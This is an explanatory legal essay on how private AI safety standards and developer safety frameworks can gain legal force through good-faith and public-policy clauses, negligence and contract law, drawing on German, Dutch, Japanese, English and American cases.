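# How private AI ethics standards become legally binding through good-faith and public-policy clauses

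## Private AI standards and the law that gives them force

A private standard is a rule written by a company, trade body or standards organisation rather than by a legislature. A growing number of them apply to artificial intelligence, and they cover how developers should test and document their models, which risks they should look for and when they should hold a product back. Usually nobody has a legal duty to follow them, but courts can give them force. A judge deciding whether a firm acted "in good faith" or took reasonable care needs some measure of what honest or careful firms do, and a standard from within the trade is an obvious source. The same document may also become a term of a contract, or mislead a customer who relied on it.

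### Three kinds of private standard

Standards organisations write the most formal private AI standards. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, define standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something. They separate technical standards in the narrow sense, which fix interfaces, data formats or test procedures, from management standards, which set out how an organisation should run its processes and handle its risks. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued in December 2023. It is strictly a management standard, though people often call everything standards organisations publish "technical". It sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which a firm oversees its AI work. An outside auditor can certify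 that the firm meets them, but the certificate covers the firm's procedures and does not show that any particular model is safe.

An industry code or joint commitment is a text that several firms sign. The main example in AI is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 ("frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models). Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The commitments include no enforcement mechanism.

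A safety framework sets out how a single frontier developer will test for and limit severe risks from its own models. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic calls a "voluntary framework". It covers risk reports, outside review of those reports and internal governance. Anthropic can amend it when it chooses, whereas a standards organisation would need a committee of rival firms and academics to agree to the text.

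All three differ from a statement of ethical principles, such as a pledge to be fair or accountable. Mueller and Yoo point out that abstract principles give little guidance on how to build or use a system. "Fairness" is about as open as "good faith", so a judge gains little by using one to interpret the other, but a judge can apply a document that names a test, a deadline or a person responsible.

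### How safety frameworks arose

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. On 27 October, days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine practices for developers to consider. They included setting risk thresholds in advance, tying specific safeguards to each threshold, and preparing to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The government had asked developers to publish their policies before the summit but said it was not mandating any of the practices.

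*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists the versions of these frameworks by date. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The South Korean company Naver followed in June and the American start-up Magic in July. Seven companies published in February 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI (in draft). The Seoul signatories had promised to publish by the Paris AI summit, which was held that month.

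METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks in December 2025, and Zhu counted the same twelve in September 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts "more than a dozen", probably because of a difference in what counts as a framework. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, excludes from the twelve a Samsung framework for AI that runs on personal devices and an IBM summary of its governance practices. It also lists six Seoul signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, and neither did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

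The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the frameworks as plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling advanced models before and during deployment. The details vary considerably, but the frameworks typically have an "if-then" form, in which the developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model has it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" threshold for models that could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

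These promises change often. Anthropic's policy has been through nine versions, and the latest it lists is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes that mattered weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure deserves some caution, because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. But the Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. A claimant (the person who sues) therefore has to establish which version was in force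 on the relevant date.

Publishing a framework is also no longer entirely voluntary. As Singer and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, California now requires large developers to publish one, and its law has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### Civil law and common law

Most of continental Europe and Latin America, and much of East Asia, have civil-law systems. Their private law rests on a code, a comprehensive statute that covers contracts, property and liability for harm in short, general articles. Judges start from an article and apply it to the case. Earlier judgments mostly do not formally bind later courts, though lower courts seldom depart from a settled line of supreme-court decisions, and judges draw heavily on scholarly commentaries. When a case involves a new technology, the judge usually asks which existing article covers it and what that article must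 now mean.

England, Ireland, Australia, India, most of Canada and nearly all of the United States have common-law systems. Judges in these systems developed contract and negligence law case by case, and a higher court's rulings bind the courts below it. Legislatures can override these rulings and often do. Lawyers argue largely by comparing the facts of a new case with those of earlier ones. In the United States, contract and negligence are mainly matters of state law, so the rules in California may differ from those in New York. A jury often decides whether the defendant was careful. Much of the argument over a private standard is therefore about whether the jury may see the document and how much weight it may give it.

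### General clauses, good faith and public policy

Drafters of legal codes cannot foresee every situation, so they deliberately left some rules, called general clauses, for judges to fill in case by case. The classic example is section 242 of the German Civil Code, which requires a party who owes something to perform as good faith requires, taking customary practice into account.

Lawyers use the term "concretisation" for deriving a specific duty from an open clause. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system for sorting emergency patients, and the contract does not cover faults that the supplier discovers after delivery. The supplier finds one and tells nobody. The judge first asks whether the contract or a more specific article settles the matter. If neither does, the judge turns to good faith and asks what a hospital could fairly expect of an honest supplier in that trade. To answer this, the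 judge can consult trade custom, professional codes or a standard that calls for prompt notice of serious faults. The judge may derive a duty to warn from this material and then ask whether the supplier performed it. The legal source of the duty is still the civil code, and the judge is free to reject the standard as too lax, too strict or too obviously in the interest of the firms behind it.

Good faith, the duty of contracting parties to deal honestly and fairly with each other, is broader in civil law than in common law. American courts apply it to the performance of every contract, but they use it mainly to stop one party from depriving the other of the contract's benefits, and are reluctant to add obligations the parties never discussed. English law has no general duty of good faith, though courts recognise one in certain kinds of contract.

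Public policy means the basic public interests that courts protect even against a private agreement. Civil codes often pair it with "good morals", and common-law courts refuse to enforce contracts that violate their own version of it. Good faith governs how the parties must treat each other under their agreement, while public policy limits what they may agree to. A private standard is harder to use in an argument about public policy than in one about good faith, because the judge has to be satisfied that it reflects an interest of society at large and not merely the habits of a trade.

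### Claims in negligence and in contract

Negligence is the common-law claim for harm caused by carelessness, and it does not depend on a contract. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a clinic's computers and the clinic sues the model's developer for negligence, the clinic must prove all five elements of the claim to win.

1. Duty of care: the developer had a legal obligation to take care not to harm people in the clinic's position. Judges decide this as a question of law, and they hesitate where the immediate cause was somebody else's crime.
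2. Standard of care: this is how much care the duty demanded, usually what a reasonable developer would have done, given how likely and how grave the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent it.
3. Breach: the developer's conduct fell below that standard.
4. Causation: the break-in would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between them is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.
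5. Damage: the clinic suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates. Injury to people or property qualifies, while courts are much slower to compensate purely financial loss.

Private standards bear mostly on the standard of care, though they can also matter to duty where a firm has publicly taken on a protective task. They help less with causation, which may be the hardest part of the clinic's case, since the developer will answer that the criminal could have done the same with other tools. The Frontier Model Forum's criteria for which risks belong in a framework include a similar question, whether a model creates more risk than existing tools such as search engines.

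In a contract claim, the claimant must show that a contract existed, that it contained a certain promise, that the other side broke that promise, and that loss followed. Care is usually no defence in common-law systems, so a supplier that promised to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but lost it has broken the contract however hard it tried. Some civil codes, including Germany's, let a party avoid damages by proving that it was not at fault. Contract damages aim to put the claimant in the position it would have been in had the contract been performed, while negligence damages aim to put it in the position it would have been in without the harm. With some exceptions, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so the clinic generally cannot bring a contract claim unless it was the developer's customer.

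### Three effects a private standard can have

A private standard becomes a binding rule when a contract makes compliance a term or a statute makes it compulsory. The court then compares the firm's conduct with the text. The other party sues to enforce a contract, while the state normally enforces a statute through a regulator or attorney general. The legislature may also give individuals a right to sue. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how definite the text is, and current frameworks are often indefinite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them.

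More often a standard serves as evidence, helping a court decide what a legal rule such as "take reasonable care" or "act in good faith" required. Whether a firm followed the standard does not automatically settle its liability, partly because a whole trade can be careless. The typical claimant is an injured person who has no contract with the firm. A contract partner can use the same evidence if the contract promised reasonable care without defining it, and so can a public authority that has to prove a firm acted unreasonably. Vague wording matters less here than in a binding rule, since even a loose commitment to test for a danger suggests that the developer knew of it.

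A standard can also create an expectation that the law protects, even if the firm never agreed to anything. In some circumstances, it is enough that the firm announced it would follow certain rules and others relied on the announcement. A customer who bought because of the announcement may have a claim for misrepresentation, or may argue that good faith bars the firm from going back on its word. Someone who has no contract with the firm may be able to sue if it took on a protective task and did it carelessly. Consumer authorities can pursue deceptive statements, and in many countries competitors can too. Such claims rest on a gap between what the firm said and what it did, so a developer that never published a framework might not face them.

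### The routes into court

- Judges in civil-law countries draw on outside codes to decide what good faith requires of contracting parties.
- Parties write a standard into their contract, or a court interprets the contract in its light.
- A court relies on a code of professional ethics when it decides whether an agreement or a dismissal offends public policy.
- Civil-law courts use standards to work out what care a firm owes to people with whom it has no contract.
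- Common-law courts admit industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care required.
- An injured person uses a company's own published rules to show what it knew or what it had undertaken to do.
- Competitors, consumers or public authorities attack a false claim of compliance as unfair competition or deception.
- A legislature requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to follow them.

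## How civil-law judges fill good-faith clauses with outside codes

Two provisions of the German Civil Code apply good faith to every contract. Under section 157, judges interpret contracts "as required by good faith, taking customary practice into consideration", and section 242 sets the same standard for performance. Judges use section 157 to work out what the parties agreed, including on points they forgot to address, and section 242 to decide how the parties must treat each other while carrying out the agreement. Neither provision lists any duties, but both refer to customary practice, and a lawyer who wants a court to consider a private code usually starts with that reference.

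### From the clause to a duty

In the case of the hospital whose supplier found a fault and kept quiet, the judge has to work out what the hospital could fairly expect. *Ethics in the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (Gabriel, 2017) offers a working definition of good faith as behaviour within the reasonable expectations of the other party. The Principles are model rules that businesses can choose for international contracts, but the definition suits most civil codes. The test is objective, so the managers' sincere belief that silence was acceptable does not help the supplier.

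What a hospital may expect depends partly on what suppliers do. To show what they do, the hospital can call an expert witness or produce a code in which the suppliers' trade association asks members to report serious faults within three days. Such a code suggests that suppliers report faults, or at least think they should, but practice can fall well short of what they think they should do. Gabriel gives the example of child labour, which nearly everyone condemns. So many textile manufacturers use it that he doubts whether avoiding it is a usage traders regularly observe.

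Before relying on the code, the judge will ask who wrote it. If hospitals helped draft it, it probably reflects what both sides of the market consider fair. If suppliers wrote it alone, a rule that burdens them is still credible, since they had little reason to exaggerate their own duties, but a rule that excuses them is much less credible. The judge will also ask how much of the trade the association represents and whether firms outside it behave the same way. The judge cannot use the code to weaken a mandatory statutory protection or to create a duty that the legislature considered and rejected.

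If the code passes these tests, the judge still has to formulate the duty. The judge might require the supplier to promptly report any fault that could delay urgent treatment, with no mention of three days. Strictly, the ruling settles only the dispute between these two parties. But other courts may adopt the same duty, and German commentators sort such decisions into groups of typical cases, so after some years a lawyer can look up a duty that does not appear in the Civil Code.

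### The drug industry's code on gifts to doctors

In 2010, the German Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) explained how far a judge can rely on a trade code. The case concerned the FSA, a voluntary self-regulation association of drug companies whose code limits what members may offer to doctors. *Offensive der Pharmafirmen* (MMW-Fortschritte der Medizin, 2010) reports that the 2010 edition of the code barred companies from paying for entertainment and leisure at scientific training events. The association accused a non-member company of breaking the code's narrow limits on gifts at such an event.

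The association sued under section 3 of the Act against Unfair Competition, which prohibits unfair commercial practices. "Unfair" is a general clause like "good faith". It governs how firms compete, not how contract partners treat each other, but judges face the same problem of deciding what it means. The appeal court found for the association. Bayerisches Ärzteblatt (2010), a medical journal, described a similar appeal judgment, possibly the same one, in which the court treated the code as an indication of what was fair for all pharmaceutical companies, including non-members.

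The BGH reversed the decision. In the central passage, quoted in Wickert's *Binden Verbandsrichtlinien auch aussenstehende Nichtmitglieder* (2011), the court reasoned that a code may show that a practice exists in a trade, but a firm that departs from the practice does not act unfairly for that reason alone. Competition would suffer if judges turned what is usual into a norm. An association's rules are therefore at most an indication of unfairness, and the court must still reach its own conclusion from the values in the Act.

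There is good reason to worry that enforcing trade codes against outsiders would reduce competition. Free events for doctors, for example, are an expensive form of marketing that established companies may be glad to drop. Members of a trade group could agree to stop competing in some costly way and then have judges impose the agreement on a newcomer. The worry is weaker in a contract case, where the code protects a customer rather than the firms that wrote it, but a demanding safety code can still burden small entrants more than large incumbents.

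Wickert, a lawyer who advises associations, thinks the result was obvious. In his view, a code binds an association's members because they accepted the association's rules when they joined, and only the legislature can bind everybody else. He accepts that a code adopted by most of an industry is some evidence of the industry's customs. He applies the same reasoning to DIN standards, the technical standards of the German Institute for Standardisation, which engineers often treat as law.

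Under German competition law, associations can apply to have their codes recognised as competition rules. The FSA did this for its amended code in 2008, and the drug commission of the German Medical Association called for clear, binding and monitored standards in its comment on the application (AkdÄ's *Stellungnahme der Arzneimittelkommission der deutschen Ärzteschaft* (2008)). Recognition means that the competition authority will not act against the rules, but it does not make them binding on outsiders.

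The BGH returned to this point in a case about egg donation, which German doctors' professional codes forbid them to assist. The BGH (2015) cited its FSA ruling and held that a breach of this ban, though unlawful, was not automatically unfair competition, because the ban does not regulate market conduct. A rule can therefore be legally binding on a profession and still be unsuitable for filling a particular general clause.

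### The Dutch corporate governance code

Dutch law calls good faith "reasonableness and fairness". Article 3:12 of the Dutch Civil Code directs judges applying this standard to consider generally recognised principles of law, the legal convictions held in the Netherlands, and the social and personal interests at stake. It thus expressly tells Dutch judges to consider what people believe the law should require, whereas German judges look to customary practice, which is mostly what people do. A code of conduct is better evidence of such beliefs than of actual practice.

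The code that reached the Dutch courts covers the management of listed companies. A committee under Morris Tabaksblat, a former head of Unilever, published a draft in July 2003, took comments, and presented the final text that December. Its preamble, reprinted in revised form in the government gazette (Staatscourant (2009)), describes the principles as broadly held general views on good corporate governance. A decree requires listed companies to report each year whether they follow the code and to explain any departure, a rule known as "comply or explain". For the revised code, this duty applied to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2009, according to Staatsblad (2009), the official journal of Dutch legislation.

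When the government introduced the reporting duty in 2004, the minister wrote that a corporate governance code was meant to guide directors and shareholders, not to answer legal questions (Memelink 2010, *De invloed van de Corporate Governance Code op het vermogensrecht*). Shareholders and companies soon cited the code in court anyway.

In the *ABN AMRO* case of 2007, the bank's board had agreed to sell its American subsidiary LaSalle to Bank of America without asking the shareholders. The Dutch Supreme Court, the Hoge Raad, held that the board did not need their approval. It found too little support for requiring it in the statute or in the general legal conviction prevailing in the Netherlands, as expressed in the governance code among other places. The court also wanted boards to be able to act quickly and outsiders to be able to rely on a company's written rules. The ruling gave the code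 standing as a statement of what the Dutch believe the law requires, but the shareholders lost, partly because the code did not contain the duty they wanted.

The *ASMI* case of 2010 ended the same way. A British pension fund and an American hedge fund, which held 15% and 6% of the listed company ASM International, wanted to replace its chief executive and supervisory directors. The Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court for company disputes in Amsterdam, had held that the supervisory board should mediate between the shareholders and management. The Hoge Raad (2010) confirmed that the code helps determine what reasonableness and fairness require inside a company under article 2:8 of the Civil Code, and what counts as a director performing their task properly under article 2:9, but it found no duty to mediate. As a minister explained to the Tweede Kamer (2010), the lower house of parliament,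 supervisory directors can still choose to mediate where they think it serves the company.

Commentators disagree about whether *ASMI* gave the code a basis in statute. Two company lawyers, Assink and Schouten, think it did, while the note published with the case report calls this debatable. The cautious reading is probably better, because in both cases the court could have reached its result without the code, and a remark that a court does not need for its decision is weak support for a new duty.

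In the *Versatel* case, the Enterprise Chamber did enforce the code. The telecoms company Tele2 had bought most of Versatel and planned a merger that the remaining shareholders thought would force them out. Everyone on the new supervisory board had links to Tele2. The Enterprise Chamber appointed temporary supervisory directors to decide on the merger and later forbade Versatel to depart from the code's principle on conflicts of interest. The Hoge Raad upheld the order in September 2007. Maeijer, who annotated the decision, objected that this put the code on the same level as statute, which went too far given the code's purpose. Memelink answers that the order was an interim measure for one company, and that a court may impose a rule temporarily even where companies are normally free to depart from it.

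The code had the least effect where an employer had made explicit promises. After the financial crisis, several managers sued ABN AMRO for bonuses and severance pay that the bank no longer wished to pay in full. In December 2008 an Amsterdam judge saw no ground for applying the code and awarded one former director about €8 million. In October 2009 judges in Utrecht decided nine parallel cases in which the bank cited the revised code as one sign that public opinion on pay had changed. They accepted that the crisis was an unforeseen circumstance but enforced the terms, because the bank had guaranteed them in writing to keep these managers. That same week a different Amsterdam judge rejected the claim of a manager who had a weaker promise, relying on the bank's condition, its state aid and the public criticism of bonuses. The code may have reflected the change in opinion, but the strength of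 the promise seems to have mattered more.

Memelink also suggested that a code's rules can become customary law if companies follow them consistently and believe they must. The rules would then bind companies as law, not only serve as an aid to interpretation. She thought this might happen to parts of the governance code. The code's "comply or explain" design makes it harder, because a company that may depart from a rule by giving reasons has little cause to regard the rule as compulsory.

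### Companies' own commitments in Germany and Japan

A court's task is easier when the firm itself promised to follow the code. Patrick Leyens, a law professor, sorts such promises into four kinds in his chapter of Baum, Bälz and Dernauer's *Self-regulation in Private Law in Japan and Germany* (2018). They differ in which version of the code applies and how the firm can get out of the promise.

| Kind of commitment | How it arises | Which version counts | How the firm can end it |
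|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | The code restates existing law, so the promise adds nothing | The law in force | It cannot |
| Contract | The parties write the code into their agreement | Normally the version at signing | Only if the other side agrees |
| Charter | The firm tells a customer before signing that it belongs to an association with rules of conduct | The current version | By leaving the association and telling the customer, who may then terminate |
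| Disclosure | The firm announces to the public that it follows a code | The version it announced | By withdrawing the announcement, for the future only |

The customer's right to terminate under a charter is Leyens's own proposal for reconciling the customer's expectations with the firm's constitutional freedom to leave an association. The rule that a contract adopts the code as it stood at signing also has exceptions. In a 1998 case, a producer promised to meet a technical standard when everyone in the trade already knew a stricter version was coming, and the BGH held the producer to the new version.

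Where the contract does not mention a code, German courts can add it by filling the gap, but Leyens argues that common use in the industry is not enough. The court needs signs that these particular parties would have included the code had they thought of it, because they may have settled for the legal minimum to save money. A price well below the market rate would suggest that they did. Some scholars in the 1960s wanted courts to add whatever duties are typical of a type of transaction, but most scholars now reject the idea because it ignores what the parties wanted. The UNIDROIT Principles are more generous to the customer. As Gabriel explains, a widely known and regularly observed trade usage becomes part of the contract whatever the parties intended, unless they exclude it. In his view, whether a company that publicly signs up to a voluntary scheme such as the United Nations Global Compact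 has promised compliance in every contract it makes depends on the facts of each case.

Japanese private law has similar tools. Article 1 of the Japanese Civil Code requires people to exercise rights and perform duties in good faith, and under article 92 custom prevails over the Code's optional rules if the parties meant to follow it. A Japanese court therefore has to ask what the parties intended before it relies on a custom, much as Leyens would have a German court do before it adds a code. One Japanese example in the volume is the Stewardship Code. Institutional investors publicly accept its principles, then either follow them or explain why they do not. In Leyens's scheme this is disclosure, and an investor could withdraw its acceptance for the future.

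A customer who relies on a firm's commitment also has to prove that the firm broke it, which is difficult when the commitment concerns the firm's internal work. A buyer can measure a steel pipe against a standard but cannot see how a credit-rating agency checked its data. Leyens would leave the burden of proof with the customer but require the firm to set out what it did to comply. He regards this as "nothing more than holding one to the given word". German courts already expect manufacturers to show that their production processes were adequate.

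### The legitimacy objection

Private bodies have no mandate to make law, and a judge who fills a general clause with their rules may be giving them one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1987) took this objection seriously in a case about two lawyers. One had disparaged a medical expert's report, and the other had accused a judge of unequal treatment. The bar disciplined both under section 43 of the Federal Lawyers' Act, a general clause requiring lawyers to practise conscientiously and be worthy of trust. Disciplinary bodies had long interpreted this clause using guidelines written by the bar itself.

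The court ruled for both lawyers. The constitution allows restrictions on the freedom to practise an occupation only if they have a statutory basis, and the more severe the restriction, the more of it the legislature must decide itself. The guidelines were not legal norms, and the bar had no power to adopt them as binding rules. The court therefore held that disciplinary bodies could no longer use them even indirectly, to interpret section 43. It allowed an exception, until the legislature reformed the law, where the justice system could not function without them. *Richtlinien des anwaltlichen Standesrechts kein Hilfsmittel zur Auslegung und Konkretisierung* (Sachs 1989) discusses the ruling together with the limits of the ban on advertising by lawyers, which the court dealt with on the same day.

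The Munich bar (RAK München) later defended the decision in *Zur Entwicklung der Fachanwaltschaften*, which maintains that only enacted law binds and that tradition plays at most a part in interpreting it. In 1994 the legislature supplied the missing mandate by allowing an elected assembly of lawyers to adopt binding professional rules.

A defender of the usual practice in contract cases can reply that the bar was exercising public power, since lawyers had to belong to it and it could punish them. Two companies in a contract dispute are equals, and the Civil Code requires the judge to consider customary practice. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because a judgment in a private dispute is still an act of the state, and German courts accept that constitutional rights influence private law, mainly through general clauses.

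In the FSA case, the BGH treated codes only as evidence of what a trade does and left the judgment of right and wrong to the court. The Constitutional Court had earlier been stricter, refusing to let the bar's guidelines serve even as an aid to interpretation. The BGH's approach is sound in principle, but a judge who knows little about a technical field may simply adopt the code's standard. Codes are safest as evidence when the judge can check them against something else, such as how firms actually behaved.

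Leyens offers a better reply for cases in which a firm has committed itself to a code. Scholars who want a code to be legitimate before it has legal effects ask whether the people it affects agreed to it or helped draft it. He points out that these tests suit a relationship in which one side makes rules for the other, and that a firm that commits itself need not be in that position. It can hardly complain that it had no say. But this justifies using the code only against the firm that made the promise. It doesn't justify using the code against a competitor, or letting the firm use its own rules against a customer who never accepted them.

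### What this means for an AI safety framework

No civil-law court appears to have filled a good-faith clause with an AI safety framework or AI ethics guidelines, but decisions on older codes give a fair idea of how one would do so.

Suppose a German bank licenses a model for its customer service. When the bank signs, the developer's published framework includes a promise to test every major new version for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. The contract does not mention the framework. A year later the developer replaces the model with a new version but does not run the tests, and criminals use the new version through the bank's service to access customer accounts. The bank argues that an honest developer would have run the tests or warned the bank.

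The legitimacy objection gives the developer little help here, because the developer wrote the promise itself. A better defence would be that it had changed the framework. According to Leyens, a public announcement binds a firm only until the firm withdraws it. Developers revise their frameworks often and, if Zhu's count is right, usually weaken them. If the developer had publicly dropped the promise before it replaced the model, the bank would need to show that the promise had become part of the contract. The developer's position would be much weaker if it had dropped the tests first and announced the change afterwards.

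If the developer had never published a framework and the bank relied on those of the developer's competitors, the dispute would be close to the FSA case. Few developers have published frameworks, and the thresholds in them differ and change from year to year, so a judge could not treat any particular threshold as customary. The bank would do better to rely on what the frameworks have in common, above all the practice of testing the most capable models for severe risks before release. It would still have to show that developers actually run these tests and that a customer in its position could expect them.

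A developer might also argue in its defence that it did everything its own framework required. This argument deserves little weight, because a framework that one developer wrote, and can rewrite, is no evidence that its customers agreed to its limits. By contrast, the governance code that the Hoge Raad gave weight to came from a committee that consulted the public, and a decree required companies to report on it. A wider group writes a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard mainly concerns procedures and would rarely settle whether a particular test was necessary. In the European Union, a judge would also have to check either document against the AI Act and could not let it lower the Act's requirements.

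Good faith is a poor way to enforce commitments on the risks that frameworks mainly address, such as biological weapons. Gabriel notes that the ethical duties in contract law are owed to the other party, and that duties to society must come from elsewhere. The bank can expect its supplier to protect the bank's systems and warn it of faults. It would struggle to argue that the supplier owes it a duty to stop the model from helping a stranger make a biological weapon. The victims of such an attack would have no contract with the developer and would have to rely on tort law, the civil-law counterpart of negligence.

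## When a code becomes part of a contract

Common-law judges have no general clause like section 242 for bringing in an outside code, so a customer who wants to enforce one usually has to show that it is part of the contract. The contract may name the code, or firms in a trade may follow a practice so regularly that the law assumes both sides had it in mind. The narrower common-law duty of good faith can sometimes help too. European Union legislation measures digital products for consumers against outside standards, whatever the contract provides.

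### Express reference

A contract can expressly require the supplier to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 or a particular safety framework. A careful drafter also specifies the version. If the clause refers to the supplier's own framework "as amended from time to time", the supplier can change its obligations without the customer's consent.

Companies with long supply chains have the most experience with this technique. Mouttotos's *The UNIDROIT Principles on International Commercial Contracts and Sustainable Development* describes how they write labour and environmental codes of conduct into supply contracts as warranties, meaning promises about the goods or how the supplier makes them. Courts may still refuse to enforce these clauses if the wording is vague or the person suing is not a party to the contract. Even a buyer who proves a breach may recover almost nothing, because a shirt sewn by children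 may sell for the same price as any other. A customer whose AI supplier skipped a promised test has the same problem if the model works well, and may get more from a right to end the contract than from damages.

Contracts for AI systems often refer to "good industry practice" instead of a named code. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association, has published model AI clauses in supplier-friendly and customer-friendly versions. Sanchez-Graells, in *More model contractual AI clauses*, found that most of the important duties in the customer-friendly version depend on this phrase, including those on security, user training and unlawful discrimination. Under one clause, the supplier must explain on request the logic behind an individual output and which features contributed most to it, but only "in accordance with Good Industry Practice". The duties to include an off switch and to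 return to an earlier version when the system malfunctions are more concrete.

In its drafting notes, the society warns that the phrase is hard to apply in a developing industry, and the clauses leave the parties to define it. Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in public procurement, thinks the customer will lose out when they do. The supplier usually has the stronger bargaining position and knows the technology better, so it can accept the customer's version and then weaken it through the definition, for example by choosing standards under which suppliers assess themselves. He wants legislators to set binding requirements for how suppliers build and test AI for the public sector, so that contracts only have to divide the costs and risks.

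A buyer who has to sign before any such legislation exists may do better to leave the phrase undefined than to accept the supplier's definition. Leaving it undefined makes the outcome less certain, but it lets the buyer call experts from across the industry to say what good practice is.

A document can also acquire contractual force without being mentioned in the contract. In *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited* (High Court, 2013), the English company ITC had licensed a Singaporean distributor to sell Manchester United fragrances. The contract gave no launch dates, but ITC had set them out in earlier letters. Mr Justice Leggatt treated the letters as collateral warranties, which are binding promises made alongside the main contract. ITC had written that it "will" launch the products on those dates, not merely that it intended to, and it knew the distributor would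 rely on the dates when seeking orders.

A framework that states "we will not deploy" a model without certain safeguards is closer to those letters than one that describes the developer's aims. But ITC wrote to one buyer about one deal, while a developer publishes its framework for everybody. A customer would have a much stronger argument if the developer had sent it the framework during negotiations, perhaps in answer to a security question.

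### Usage of trade

In American law, section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted with some variations, covers practices that the parties never wrote down. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, defines a usage of trade as a practice with "such regularity of observance" in a place, vocation or trade that a party can justifiably expect the other side to follow it in their transaction. The usage counts if the parties work in that trade, or if they know or should know of it. It can explain, add to or qualify a term in the contract.

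A party relying on a trade usage must prove as a fact that the usage exists and how far it extends, and must give the other side enough notice to avoid unfair surprise. If a trade code embodies the usage, the judge interprets the code as a question of law. In a jury trial, the jury would therefore decide whether developers actually test their models before release, while the judge would decide what the code's wording on testing means. Publishing a code does not prove that anyone follows it, as in the German case about the drug industry's code.

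Trade usage is probably more useful for explaining a word than for creating a duty. Suppose a contract promises that the supplier has "red-teamed" every release, meaning that testers have tried to make the model misbehave, and the supplier had two of its own programmers try a few prompts for an afternoon. If suppliers regularly use the word for a structured exercise with written results, the customer can argue that the contract promised one. If the contract did not mention testing, the customer would have to prove that testing is so regular in the trade that neither side needed to mention it.

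A court must read a contract's express terms as consistent with a trade usage where that is reasonable, but otherwise the express terms prevail. A supplier can therefore override a trade usage of testing new versions before release by stating in the contract that it may release them untested.

The rule is also limited in scope, because the UCC's main contract provisions cover sales of goods, and a customer who uses a model over the internet is arguably buying a service. The difference may not matter much, since the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, applies a similar rule on trade usage to contracts generally.

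### Good faith in England, Canada and the United States

*Yam Seng* is also the English judgment that comes closest to the civil-law method. Leggatt reasoned that people make contracts against a background of shared norms, some of them specific to a trade. The most basic is honesty, and others are standards of commercial dealing so widely accepted that the parties assume them without stating them. To decide whether someone has broken these norms, a judge asks whether reasonable and honest people would regard the conduct as commercially unacceptable. A trade code could help the judge decide.

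Leggatt doubted that English law was ready to imply a duty of good faith in every commercial contract. He was willing to imply one where the parties, judged objectively, must have intended it. He also thought that long-term "relational" contracts, such as joint ventures and franchises, might require the parties to share information.

The following month, the Court of Appeal was more cautious in *Mid Essex*, a dispute between a hospital trust and its caterer. Fenwick Elliott's *Mid-Essex Hospital Services NHS Trust v Compass Group UK and Ireland Ltd* reports that clause 3.5 of their contract required them to "co-operate with each other in good faith", and that the trial judge found the trust had broken it. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Building Law Monthly's *The meaning of good faith and material breach*, it read the clause as a duty to work together honestly towards two stated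 objectives, which were passing on information efficiently and enabling the trust to get the full benefit of the contract. In a passage quoted in NBS's *Does the Duty of Good Faith have any place in English contracts?*, the court added that parties who want a duty of good faith must impose it expressly.

Even an express duty may have little effect. Mitchell's *Behavioural Standards in Contracts and English Contract Law* (2016) discusses a contract in which Fujitsu and IBM agreed to have regard to "partnering principles" and be "open, honest, clear and reliable". The judge gave the principles no weight against the contract's detailed exclusions of liability. In another case, Portsmouth council had promised to deal fairly and in good faith with its highways contractor, but the court confined the promise to the part of the contract where it appeared. Mitchell finds that judges are more willing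 to enforce a standard of behaviour when it governs a specific decision. A supplier's promise to decide in good faith whether a new version needs more testing therefore protects a customer better than a general commitment to responsible AI.

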